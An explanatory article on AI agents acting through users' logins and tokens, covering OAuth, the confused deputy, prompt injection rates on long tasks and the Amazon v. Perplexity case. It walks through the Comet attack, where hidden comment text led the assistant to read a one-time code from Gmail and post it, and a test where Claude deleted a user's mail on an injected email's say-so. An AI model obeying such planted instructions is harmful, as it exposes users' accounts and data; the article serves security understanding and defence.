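# AI agents that act through a user's own logins, tokens and permissions, and why this fails on long tasks

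## How an agent comes to act as its user

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions in other software, such as reading a mailbox, editing a file, filling in a form or running a command. Most of that software requires a login, so agents often use the logins, tokens and permissions of the person who set the task. This arrangement is the borrowed-credential model. The mail service or online shop receives a request with that person's credentials and handles it like any other request from them.

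Acting through a user's own login works well for short jobs while the user is present. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a whitepaper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, South (2025) judged that existing methods serve agents well inside a single organisation's systems while the user is present. He was less confident about agents that work across organisations, with a lot of autonomy, or after the user has moved on. In those cases, attackers can steal tokens or hijack agents, and permissions can allow more than the task needs. It can also be hard to establish who acted, who approved the action and who is accountable for it.

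### Three ways to borrow access

The simplest way for an agent to act as its user is through a browser where the user has already logged in. After a login, a website gives the browser a session cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with every later request. The site treats whoever holds the cookie as the user. The agent needs no further credentials, because when it clicks and types, the browser attaches the cookie to the resulting requests. This works on almost any site that a person can use, including the many that offer no API (a channel through which one program makes requests of another). South warns that, by working through the browser, such agents bypass all the controls that services have built into their APIs. He gives OpenAI's Operator as an example, and thinks it is nearly impossible to tell such an agent's actions from the user's.

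The second way is a connection that the user approves. In an AI product's settings, the user chooses to connect a calendar or a file store, then confirms on that service's page. The product then receives a token. This process uses OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application access to an account without sharing the password. Many products make their connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for linking language models to outside tools and data. The first version of MCP had no authentication, but its developers have since adopted OAuth. Even so, there are often two connections to secure, one from the agent to an MCP server and another from that server to the service, and South found that the second often relied on custom code.

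In the third way, the user doesn't have to connect the agent to anything, because the credentials are already on the user's machine. A programmer's laptop may hold API keys in configuration files, keys for remote servers, and the saved logins of command-line tools. A coding agent that the programmer starts in a terminal normally runs under the programmer's own account. The operating system lets it read what the programmer can read, and it can use any tool that the programmer has logged in to. The same happens with desktop assistants used by people who don't write software. *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to clean up her downloads folder. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. The agent needs access to only that folder, but no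 standard turns such a request into a narrow permission on the device, and developers often install the agent's local component with the user's full rights.

| Way in | What the agent uses | What limits it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged-in browser | Session cookie | Whatever the user may do on the site | Logging out, or the session's expiry |
| OAuth connection | Access and refresh tokens | The user's own rights and the kinds of access the user approved | Expiry, or revocation by the user or an administrator |
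| Keys and command-line logins | Stored keys, saved logins, the rights of the user's account on the machine | Whatever each key or account allows | Expiry, or someone deleting or replacing the key |

### What OAuth replaced, and how a grant works

Before OAuth, an application that needed data from a user's account on another service asked for the password. For example, a social network that offered to find a new member's friends would ask for the member's email login and copy the address book. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021), an IETF draft revision of the standard, lists the problems with this practice, starting with the application having to store the credentials for future use. A password also gives access to the whole account, so a site that needed only the address book could also read or delete the mail. The user could shut out one application only by changing the password,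 which shut out all the others too.

OAuth lets an application use a limited, revocable token instead of the user's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes how an application can get limited access to a service, either on behalf of the account's owner, after the owner approves, or on its own behalf. The borrowed-credential model uses the first method. The second is closer to agent identity, in which the agent has its own accounts and permissions.

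A grant is easiest to follow with an example, and Chen and colleagues supply one. On Monday morning Alice asks her AI assistant to help her plan a picnic for Saturday. The assistant first has to see whether she is free. In the usual form of the grant, the steps are these:

1. The assistant sends Alice's browser to the authorization server, the system that decides whether to issue a token and what the token allows. The request carries the assistant's identifier, an address to return to, and the scopes it wants. A scope is the kind of access a token allows, in this case `calendar.read`.
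2. Alice logs in there, if she has not done so already. The assistant never handles her password. She then sees a consent screen with the application's name, the scopes in ordinary words, and a choice between allowing and denying.
3. If she allows the request, the authorization server sends her browser back to the assistant's address with a short-lived code.
4. The assistant sends the code directly to the authorization server and gets an access token in exchange. Under OAuth 2.1 it must also prove that it is the application that began the process, so that a thief who intercepts the code cannot redeem it.
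5. The assistant attaches the access token to each request that it makes to the calendar. The calendar service checks that the token is valid and that its scope covers the request.
6. The access token soon expires, often after about an hour. For lasting access the authorization server can also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the assistant exchanges for new access tokens without asking Alice again.

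Alice takes part only in the second step. After that, the refresh token can keep the connection going for as long as the authorization server accepts it, which at some services means months. The scope limits the kind of access but not what it is used for. With `calendar.read`, the assistant can read Alice's medical appointments as well as her plans for Saturday, and an ordinary grant doesn't record that she agreed to the access to plan a picnic. In their usual form, these tokens also work for anyone who presents them, as a session cookie does.

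This design was reasonable for the applications of 2012. A photo-printing site that asked for access to an album did one predictable thing with it, usually within minutes, and the person who had clicked "allow" was there to see the result. Chen and colleagues describe the assumption that the user is present and approves a fixed set of permissions at the start.

### Why products adopted the arrangement

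An agent that borrows its user's credentials needs no administrator. The user can connect an account or start the agent in a terminal within a minute or two. An agent with its own account needs someone to create the account, choose its permissions and close it when the work ends, a process South compares to hiring an employee and later letting them go. Some employers restrict which applications their staff may connect, so borrowing credentials is most convenient for consumers and in workplaces that leave the choice to the individual.

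The model also reuses access rules that a company may have spent years settling. An agent working with a junior analyst's credentials cannot quote board papers that the analyst has no access to. An agent with broader access of its own could quote them to the analyst, unless somebody built a second check. South therefore recommends that an agent's permissions stay consistent with those of the people who will see its output. When an employee leaves and the company closes the account, the agent generally loses access too, although a copied API key can keep working.

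*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as independent identities. The rest ran them on shared API keys (45.6%) or on credentials inherited from people. Shared keys are arguably worse for accountability, since they don't identify a particular person.

Limiting an agent to what its user can reach still gives it more access than most tasks need. People hold far more access than they use in a given week. An engineer may be able to delete systems that she has never had reason to touch, and her employer relies on her judgement to leave them alone. An agent that works through her login has the same access but not the same judgement.

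An agent impersonates a user when the receiving service can identify only the user, and acts by delegation when the service can identify both the user and the agent. An agent in a logged-in browser impersonates the user. An OAuth connection falls in between. The authorization server can identify the application it gave the token to, but South reports that services often log an agent's request in a way that can't be distinguished from the user's own. Tokens that name both the user and the agent would remove this ambiguity.

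Impersonation can harm the user. In another example from Chen and colleagues, Charlie lets a research agent use his subscription to a database of academic papers, and it starts downloading hundreds of them for a literature review. The database's operators see what looks like an attack or bulk copying and lock the account, so Charlie loses access too. They cannot slow down only the agent because nothing distinguishes its requests from Charlie's.

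### The confused deputy

Problems with borrowed authority long predate AI agents. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a story, which Hardy calls "nearly true", from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. The programmers gave the compiler permission to write to files in SYSX so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one who had come across the name BILL used it. The operating system checked that the compiler could write in SYSX and let it overwrite the billing records.

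The compiler had permission to write to BILL, but it should not have done so for a user who lacked that permission. Hardy could not find a mistake in the code, which had been correct until somebody gave the compiler that permission. Checking file names would not have solved the problem, because a user might have a legitimate reason to send output to the SYSX directory, and BILL was not the only sensitive file there. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and that of whoever ran it, and had no way to specify which to use for a given file. The programmers added a command for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two sources.

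Hardy's remedy was the capability, a single object that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for its statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user with no capability for BILL could not give the compiler one.

An agent with a person's credentials can fall into the same confusion, except that the authority belongs to the user and the misdirection comes from an outsider who wrote a web page, email or document that the agent reads during the task. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions where an agent will read them, in order to make the agent follow them. If the agent does, its request carries the user's cookie or token, so the receiving service has no obvious reason to refuse.

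The agent is in one respect worse off than the compiler, which took the harmful input in one known place, as a file name. An agent may take its instructions from a forwarded email thread or a scanned invoice, as South points out, and must work out from that material what the user has authorised. It has to interpret whether each sentence is information or an instruction. Hardy also mentioned a related problem, that a person who runs a program gives it authority, which makes Trojan horses possible. A command-line agent with its user's full rights depends on that same transfer of authority to be useful.

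### Three senses of a longer task

People who say that agents now handle longer tasks may mean any of three things, and each puts a different strain on borrowed credentials.

During a long task, access tokens expire, sessions end and people change jobs, so something has to renew or end the agent's access. A long duration doesn't necessarily add many other problems. Chen and colleagues describe a home hub that turns up the lights, sets the thermostat and starts the coffee at seven every weekday. It may run for years on one approval, and refresh tokens suit it well because its owner chose each action in advance.

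A task can also be long in the number of actions it takes and systems it touches, even if it takes little time. South describes a marketing analyst who tells an agent to move an advertising budget to wherever it will draw the most clicks. The agent might make hundreds of requests within seconds to pause campaigns, adjust bids and transfer funds. If each request required approval, the analyst would soon be approving them without reading them. When a task spans several services, the user and the agent may also not know at the start which permissions it will need.

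The last is distance from the last human instruction, meaning how much the agent has decided for itself since a person told it what to do. If a programmer works with an agent all day and corrects it every few minutes, the task is long but the distance stays small. The distance is greater for Alice's picnic. By Tuesday afternoon her assistant has checked the weather, compared parks and picked one, and it asks for permission to book the park and write to her calendar. OAuth, as Chen and colleagues put it, relies implicitly on the user's short-term memory. The consent screen lists two scopes but nothing about Monday's conversation, the park or the fee, so Alice may reasonably wonder whether the request is a phishing attempt. She must either approve a choice she has not seen or let the task fail.

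The best-known figures on longer tasks come from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that the time horizons of AI models were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, this describes the difficulty of a task rather than how long an agent can work alone, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 27-hour task might therefore take an agent an afternoon. An agent that solves a thousand one-hour problems in a row, on the other hand, may run for days, but METR would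 still count each problem as a one-hour task.

The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check. METR has found that agents do worse on messier work. The doublings also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems from 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the AI barely rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

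The horizon matters for borrowed credentials mainly because a longer one lets a user sensibly hand over a larger job in one instruction and gives them less reason to stay and watch. This leads to unattended runs, stretches of work during which the user is not watching and may have logged off. By definition, the agent still fails half of its attempts at tasks of horizon length, and it has the same access in those attempts as in the ones that succeed.

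## Browser agents: hostile web pages and a logged-in user

A browser agent operates websites much as a person does. At each step, the software sends a language model the current page, as text or a screenshot, along with the user's request and a record of the steps so far. The model chooses an action, such as clicking a button, typing in a field or opening an address, and the browser carries it out. Comparing prices at three suppliers might take dozens of steps, and at each one the model reads whatever the site's owner, advertisers and other visitors have put on the page.

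Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers such an agent as a Chrome extension. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes how the extension reads pages, follows links and fills in forms using the user's existing logins. Anthropic recommends it for internal dashboards, old systems and vendor portals that have no other way to connect to Claude.

### One session, many accounts

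The agent's requests carry the user's session cookie and come from the user's own network address, so the site can't tell from them whether the agent or the user is acting. The site could look for indirect signs, such as very fast or very regular clicking, but an agent can slow down, and some people's accessibility tools also produce odd patterns. The agent's maker could label its requests, but the site would have to trust the maker to label them, and users may object if the site then blocks their agent. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI search company, over its Comet browser also concerns who is using the account.

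The browser holds a cookie for every site where the user is still logged in, which for many people includes a bank, an employer's systems, a health portal and several shops. An agent in the browser can reach any of these accounts by opening the site, whereas an OAuth connection to a calendar reaches only the calendar. Many sites send password-reset links and one-time login codes by email, so an agent that can read the user's mail can often get into accounts where the user isn't logged in.

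The browser's same-origin policy normally prevents one site's scripts from reading another site's pages, so an advertisement on a news site can't read the mail in the next tab. But the policy restricts only the code that sites send to the browser. A user can still copy text from one tab to another, and so can an agent operating the browser for them. The agent can therefore read a comment on one site and act on it in another.

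### The attack on Comet

*Agentic Browser Security* (Chaikin and Sahib, August 2025) showed how an outsider could exploit this in Comet. Both researchers worked at Brave, which makes a rival browser. When a user clicked a button to summarise a page, Comet's built-in assistant passed part of the page to its language model without separating the user's instructions from the page's text. Anyone who could add text to the page, for example by commenting on a social media post, could therefore give the assistant instructions.

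In their demonstration, Chaikin and Sahib put instructions in a Reddit comment, behind a tag that hides text until a reader clicks on it. When a user opened the post and asked Comet for a summary, the assistant followed the hidden instructions without further input from the user. It looked up the user's email address on Perplexity's account page, then started a login that sent a one-time code to that address. It opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and read the code. It then posted the address and the code as a reply to the comment, where the attacker could use them to take over the user's Perplexity account.

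This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy, with the user's authority spread over several sites. Chaikin and Sahib concluded that the same-origin policy and similar protections were effectively useless against such an attack. They also questioned why a browser needs access to the user's email just to summarize a Reddit discussion.

Brave reported the problem on 25 July, and Perplexity acknowledged it and released a first fix two days later. Chaikin and Sahib tested that fix the next day and found it incomplete. By 13 August the attack appeared to fail, and they published their findings a week later. Further tests showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack, so they reported it again. Brave was building a similar assistant and had a commercial interest in the comparison, but Perplexity's quick first fix suggests that it took the finding seriously.

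Sahib wrote in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that Brave's later disclosures had shown the whole industry to be at severe risk. He added that OpenAI had adopted several of Brave's recommendations in its ChatGPT Atlas browser.

The repairs are difficult partly because the assistant has to read the page to summarise it. A filter that removed all instructions would also remove much of the content of a recipe or a software manual. Chaikin and Sahib recommended that browsers mark page text as untrusted before passing it to the model. They argued that the browser should still treat the model's output as potentially unsafe, because the model has read the attacker's text.

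### How often attacks succeed

Anthropic published early figures on attacks against its Chrome extension when it launched the extension as a pilot in August 2025. It tried 123 attacks covering 29 scenarios, and 23.6% succeeded when Claude had no added protection (SiliconANGLE, 2025). New safety measures cut this to 11.2%. In one test, an email claimed that messages needed deleting for security reasons, and Claude deleted the user's mail without asking. Anthropic ran all these tests in an experimental autonomous mode, so they don't measure how many attacks an attentive user would have stopped. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that such agents should be released without complete protection.

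Later tests used different attacks, so their rates don't form a single trend.

| Test | Model | Without added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025: 123 attacks in 29 scenarios | Claude in the pilot | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025: automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| 2026: stronger attacks from professional testers | Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% |
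| 2026: stronger attacks from professional testers | Claude Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |
| September 2026: 110 environments, 10 attempts each | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% |

Opus 4.5 appears twice in the table. In November 2025 Anthropic put its attack rate at 1.4% with the improved safeguards, against an attacker that combined techniques already known to work. On the 2026 test, with the strongest safeguards of November 2025, Anthropic measured 16.7%. The main difference was that professional testers had since supplied stronger attacks. An attack rate therefore applies to a particular set of attacks and can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. This is also true of the rate of under 0.08% on an Anthropic support page, which comes from tests of a version running Claude Opus 4.8 against known techniques.

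Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's safety tests, gives more detail on the September figures. The company built 110 test environments in which the agent was certain to meet an attack, in a screenshot or in the text of a page, and a program checked whether the attack had worked. Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded. With auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, none did. The version without safeguards exists only for testing, since the product always has some switched on. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and judged that all were in low-severity scenarios.

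Of the 29 successful attempts, 21 were against earlier Claude models answering in place of Fable 5.1, including 20 against Opus 4.8. An earlier model takes over when a filter detects material related to cyberattacks or biology, which happened in about 16% of attempts. A filter meant to prevent one kind of harm can therefore pass a hostile page to a model that is more vulnerable to it.

The attacks in this browser test came from tests against an older model, Opus 4.7, so an attacker working directly against Fable 5.1 might succeed more often. A separate test on coding tasks gives some idea of how much the attacker matters. The security company Gray Swan ran two versions of an automated attacker on the same 40 scenarios. The first version succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 9.26% of attempts, and the second, which had longer and more varied training, succeeded in 56.87%. Software that scans incoming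 text for injections cut the second figure to 12.80%. Anthropic considers this test much easier for the attacker than real conditions, because the attacker had trained on the same scenarios. All of the second version's successes also came through the older fallback model.

Anthropic ran the browser tests on its own products. A broader comparison comes from a benchmark that Gray Swan built with government institutes and AI developers, covering coding, tool use and control of a computer's graphical interface. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts in 1.0% of cases. Anthropic reports that the most resistant model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than Opus 5's on all its prompt injection tests.

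### What a long task does to a small rate

The success rate of a single attack understates the risk of a task in which the agent meets many attacks. Suppose each hostile page has the same probability *p* of making the agent follow its instructions, independently of the others. The agent resists all *n* pages with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, that chance is about 10% over 10 hostile pages, 50% over 69 and 63% over 100.

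| Success rate per hostile page | 10 hostile pages | 100 hostile pages | 1,000 hostile pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If an agent meets ten times as many hostile pages, the attack success rate per page must be roughly ten times lower to keep the same overall risk. If the number of hostile pages it met grew as fast as METR's time horizons, which double about every 3.6 months, that rate would have to fall tenfold every year. This is only an illustration, since a longer programming task may involve no more web pages than a short one.

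The count *n* includes only hostile pages. If one page in a hundred is hostile, an agent will read about 1,000 pages to encounter ten hostile ones. The share may be close to zero on a company's internal dashboard, but an attacker can raise the share in an inbox that accepts mail from anyone by sending more messages.

Real attack attempts aren't independent, since a model that resists an attack once will often resist it again, and one that falls for it may do so repeatedly. In the Fable 5.1 browser test, all 29 successful attacks fell in 10 of the 110 environments. If attempts had been independent, with the same average success rate, about 23% of the environments would have had at least one success in ten tries, but only 9% did. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported a similar pattern on a Gray Swan benchmark. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time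 with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If those attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%.

So the formula tends to overestimate the danger from one attacker who repeats similar attacks. It may be more accurate for an agent that visits many unrelated sites and meets a different attack on each. Repeated attacks can still create a high risk. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, when it controlled a graphical interface, succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, so the setting mattered as well as the number of attempts.

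The independence assumption also leaves out ways one attack can make the next more likely to succeed. An attacker may learn from a failure and change the wording. A successful injection can send the agent to another page the attacker controls. Text from an early page may also remain in the model's context, so an instruction in it can take effect long after the agent has left the page.

The same attack tends to work repeatedly, which increases the harm when many people use the same agent. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim. If the attack works reliably against a widely used agent, many people can lose data on the same day, even though most other attacks on that agent fail.

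None of the 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 with auto mode succeeded, but the true success rate could still be above zero. If the attempts had been independent, this result would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to 0.27%. At that rate, attackers would have about a 24% chance of succeeding at least once across 100 hostile pages. Because successes cluster, it is safer to count the 110 environments as the sample, in which case up to 2.7% of such environments could contain an attack that works. Neither limit covers kinds of attack that the testers didn't think of.

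### What the defences protect

The most direct protection is to give the agent a browser without the user's logins. In a logged-out mode, the agent works in a separate session with none of the user's cookies, so sites treat it as a new visitor. The Comet attack would have failed at its first step, because the account page would have shown a login form instead of an email address. Users lose little in this mode when the agent is looking up opening hours or comparing prices in public shops.

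Keeping the agent logged out rules out most of the work that makes a browser agent valuable, including the dashboards and vendor portals for which Anthropic recommends its extension. A logged-out agent can still reveal what the user typed in the request, or report false information from a hostile page. If the user logs in halfway through to let the agent finish a purchase, that account is exposed again. Even so, an agent with access to one shop can do much less damage than one with access to everything in the user's everyday browser. Chaikin and Sahib recommended a similar separation between agent browsing and ordinary browsing, clear enough that nobody could start the agent by accident.

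Site limits let an agent use some of the user's logins but not others. In the 2025 pilot, users could grant or withdraw Claude's access to individual sites, and eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* reported that Anthropic blocked some high-risk categories, including financial services. In the current version, a company's administrators can restrict the extension to approved domains. Restricting the assistant to Reddit would have stopped the Comet attack, because it could not have opened Gmail. A site limit would not have saved the mail that Claude deleted in Anthropic's test, because the hostile message was in the same inbox. Site limits are weakest on sites such as webmail and shared documents, where outsiders can add text and the user keeps valuable data. They also become looser as tasks grow, since a task that uses eight services needs access to at least eight sites.

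Asking for confirmation before risky actions lets the user decide whether they go ahead. In the pilot, Anthropic had Claude ask before it published something, made a purchase or shared personal data. Chaikin and Sahib wanted browsers to go further and always ask just before sending an email. Confirmation suits purchases well, because they happen at a definite moment and the user can check the item and the price. Theft of information is harder to catch. In the Comet attack, the assistant opened and read two pages before it did anything that looked like publishing. An agent can also leak data by opening a web address that contains the data, which may look like ordinary browsing.

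Confirmation prompts also require the user to be present, and someone who sees too many may start to approve them without reading. Where the model decides when to request confirmation, it may fail to do so. Tabbit's *OpenAI system card*, a software company's summary of OpenAI's own tests, gives GPT-5.6 Sol confirmation scores of 0.98 for financial actions, 0.99 for high-risk ones and 0.93 for general ones. These scores are high but leave some room for missed confirmations in a long task.

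Anthropic has since moved much of the approval from the user to software. Filters scan pages and emails before Claude acts on them and warn it about likely injections. A separate classifier compares each action Claude is about to take with the user's original request and blocks any that don't match. Users can switch this off and approve actions themselves, but Anthropic's support page lists automatic approval as the default in the side panel of Claude Cowork, another of its agent products. The check reduces privacy somewhat, since it has access to the latest screenshot and Anthropic may keep a copy.

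Automatic checks suit long tasks better than confirmation does because they don't depend on the user staying and paying attention. They also perform much better than they did in 2025. The Decoder reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 with auto mode on in 129 browser scenarios, though it also noted OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. A check against the original request can only be as precise as that request. If a user asks for a flight to London next Friday, the classifier can reasonably block a visit to the user's bank statements. If the user asks the agent to tidy an inbox and leaves for the day, deleting a few hundred emails could be what the user wanted or what an attacker requested in one of them.

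## Amazon v. Perplexity: who is using the account?

When an agent shops in a customer's logged-in browser, the shop receives requests that look like the customer's own. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity is about who is legally making those requests. Amazon says Perplexity entered Amazon customers' accounts through the assistant in Comet. Perplexity says the customers were using their own accounts with a new kind of tool. In August 2026 a federal appeals court sided with Perplexity on the anti-hacking laws but left Amazon free to try other claims.

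### Warnings, a block and a complaint

Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not use the Amazon store. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* gives Amazon's account of what followed. On 19 August 2025 Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' private accounts, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got past it. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September. On 31 October a lawyer for Amazon told Perplexity to stop at once (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued a few days later.

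Much of the dispute was about whether Comet should identify its assistant to Amazon. Every browser sends websites a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software making the request. Comet sent the same string as Google Chrome, even when its assistant was doing the shopping. Amazon wanted the string to show when an agent was active. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) notes that Amazon also said it would use this information to block the assistant. Perplexity therefore had good reason to refuse.

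In the complaint, Amazon objected that Comet's agent entered password-protected accounts while posing as a human customer. It also said that criminals could hijack the agent to steal customers' data, and that the agent spoiled the personalised shopping pages Amazon had spent decades developing. Amazon wrote that a trespass using "code rather than a lockpick" was no less unlawful (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity called the legal threats bullying. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), it said Amazon was trying to suppress a rival product that undermined Amazon's advertising.

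### Access and authorisation

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that, to win under the CFAA, Amazon must show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or beyond what it was authorised to do, obtained information from a protected computer, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

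Access and authorisation are separate questions. A thief who logs in with a stolen password accesses the account without authorisation. A company that sells the customer a keyboard doesn't access the account, so under this law it doesn't matter whether Amazon approves of the keyboard.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in northern California, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies during a case. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's systems without Amazon's authorisation, and she did not think the customers' permission changed that. She barred Perplexity from using agents in the protected parts of the site and ordered it to destroy the Amazon data they had collected. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reported that she gave Perplexity seven days to ask the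 appeals court to intervene. That court, the Ninth Circuit, suspended the order before it took effect.

Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power Ventures ran a website where people could see their contacts from several social networks in one place. In 2008 it offered users a chance to win $100 for recruiting friends and, with their permission, had invitations sent through Facebook. Facebook told the company in writing to stop and blocked its network address, but Power Ventures switched to other addresses. The court held that the company could reasonably have relied on its users' permission at first, but that after Facebook's letter it needed Facebook's permission as well.

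They compared the company to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and then brings a shotgun to the bank. The bank can ban him, even though the friend still wants him to open the box. Amazon's account of its dealings with Perplexity closely matches this case. In both, users gave permission, the website sent a letter and set up a block, and the company got around the block.

The law professor Orin Kerr proposed another test for shared passwords in *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016). Someone who uses an account with the holder's permission is authorised while acting as the holder's agent, but not when using the account for other purposes. Under this test, Comet's assistant would be authorised to buy what the customer asked for. The test would not cover an assistant that followed an attacker's hidden instructions, or a company that used the account to gather data for itself.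 *Power Ventures* gives much more weight to the website's objection than Kerr's test does.

### The Ninth Circuit's decision

The appeals court ruled on access alone, so it did not have to choose between these views of authorisation. At the hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that one could see the user as handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. He added that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy", according to Stockopedia.

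On 4 August 2026 the three judges rejected that view and vacated the injunction. They compared Comet with an ordinary browser. Like Chrome, it runs on the user's machine, requests pages from Amazon and displays what Amazon sends back. Comet's assistant also sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for the next step, and the browser carries out that step on Amazon's site. The court therefore concluded, as quoted by the law firm WSGR, that "Perplexity itself does not directly communicate with Amazon's servers".

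The judges then considered whether Perplexity had used the assistant as a tool to gain access. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and the judges took "whoever" to mean a person. They wrote that the assistant, however advanced, was a tool that helped the user access Amazon. They added that it "cannot operate wholly independently" (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026). It needed direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity's servers.

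A customer may ask only for a pack of batteries, while the model on Perplexity's servers chooses which result to open and which button to press. Amazon argued that servers giving such instructions were not passive. The judges accepted that Perplexity might receive screenshots and send instructions. But they held that this alone did not amount to entering Amazon's computers, so the route of the requests mattered more than who chose each click.

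The judges used the same point to distinguish *Power Ventures*, where the court had dealt mainly with authorisation and assumed access without much discussion. They also discussed *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 district court case about a browser extension that collected data Meta had already sent to its users.

| Case | What the software did | Whose computer contacted the site | Result on access |
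|---|---|---|---|
| *Power Ventures* (2016) | Caused messages to go out through Facebook | The company's | The court assumed that the company had access |
| *BrandTotal* (2022) | Passively collected data from pages users opened | The user's | No access by the extension's maker |
| *Amazon v. Perplexity* (2026) | Clicked and typed in the user's browser | The user's | Access by the user, probably not by Perplexity |

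Because the CFAA is also a criminal law, the judges resolved any ambiguity against liability. They worried that Amazon's reading could make criminals of customers who had helped Perplexity gain access. Amazon's claim under California law failed for the same reason as its federal claim, although the California law also covers a person who causes a computer to be accessed. Amazon's argument looks stronger there, since Perplexity's instructions do lead to the next request, but the judges thought the user caused the access.

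Amazon had also failed to show that it would suffer serious harm without the injunction. Amazon argued that the assistant might not choose the best price or product, but the judges found this harm abstract and thought customers would blame the assistant they had chosen. The judges also found the evidence of cybersecurity risk limited.

The appeals judges were assessing Amazon's chances on the evidence so far, and the case went back to the district court. They wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and that their ruling covered only access under the CFAA, on this record.

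FindLaw (2026) reported that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit on 18 August to reconsider the ruling. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reported that Amazon used the complaint to accuse Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something inconsistent with what its own servers did. If Amazon can show that Perplexity's servers did more than the judges believed, it could undermine the main factual basis of the ruling.

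### Should a shop be able to refuse agents?

Amazon had begun blocking another agent, Meta's Muse, the evening before. Amazon said Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that Muse could use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

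This comparison fits a business that takes orders itself and passes them on. A Comet user orders from her own account, which is more like sending a personal assistant to the shop. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post by a former Mozilla employee, also compares agents to executive assistants.

A human assistant usually works for one employer, though, whereas a flaw in one company's agent can expose many of Amazon's customers at once. Chaikin and Sahib's attack on Comet shows that Amazon had grounds for concern. Photographs and text on Amazon's own pages could also hide instructions to an agent. Amazon can scan them for attacks, but it has little control over how a rival's agent interprets them.

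Educated Guesswork accepts that these attacks are possible but doubts that they explain the lawsuit. Every browser has security flaws, and ordinary card fraud is probably an easier way to rob an Amazon customer. The post is more dismissive of the complaint about personalised shopping. Amazon sells advertisers prominent places in its search results, and an agent can ignore those placements. A customer who chooses Comet has decided she prefers its selection to Amazon's.

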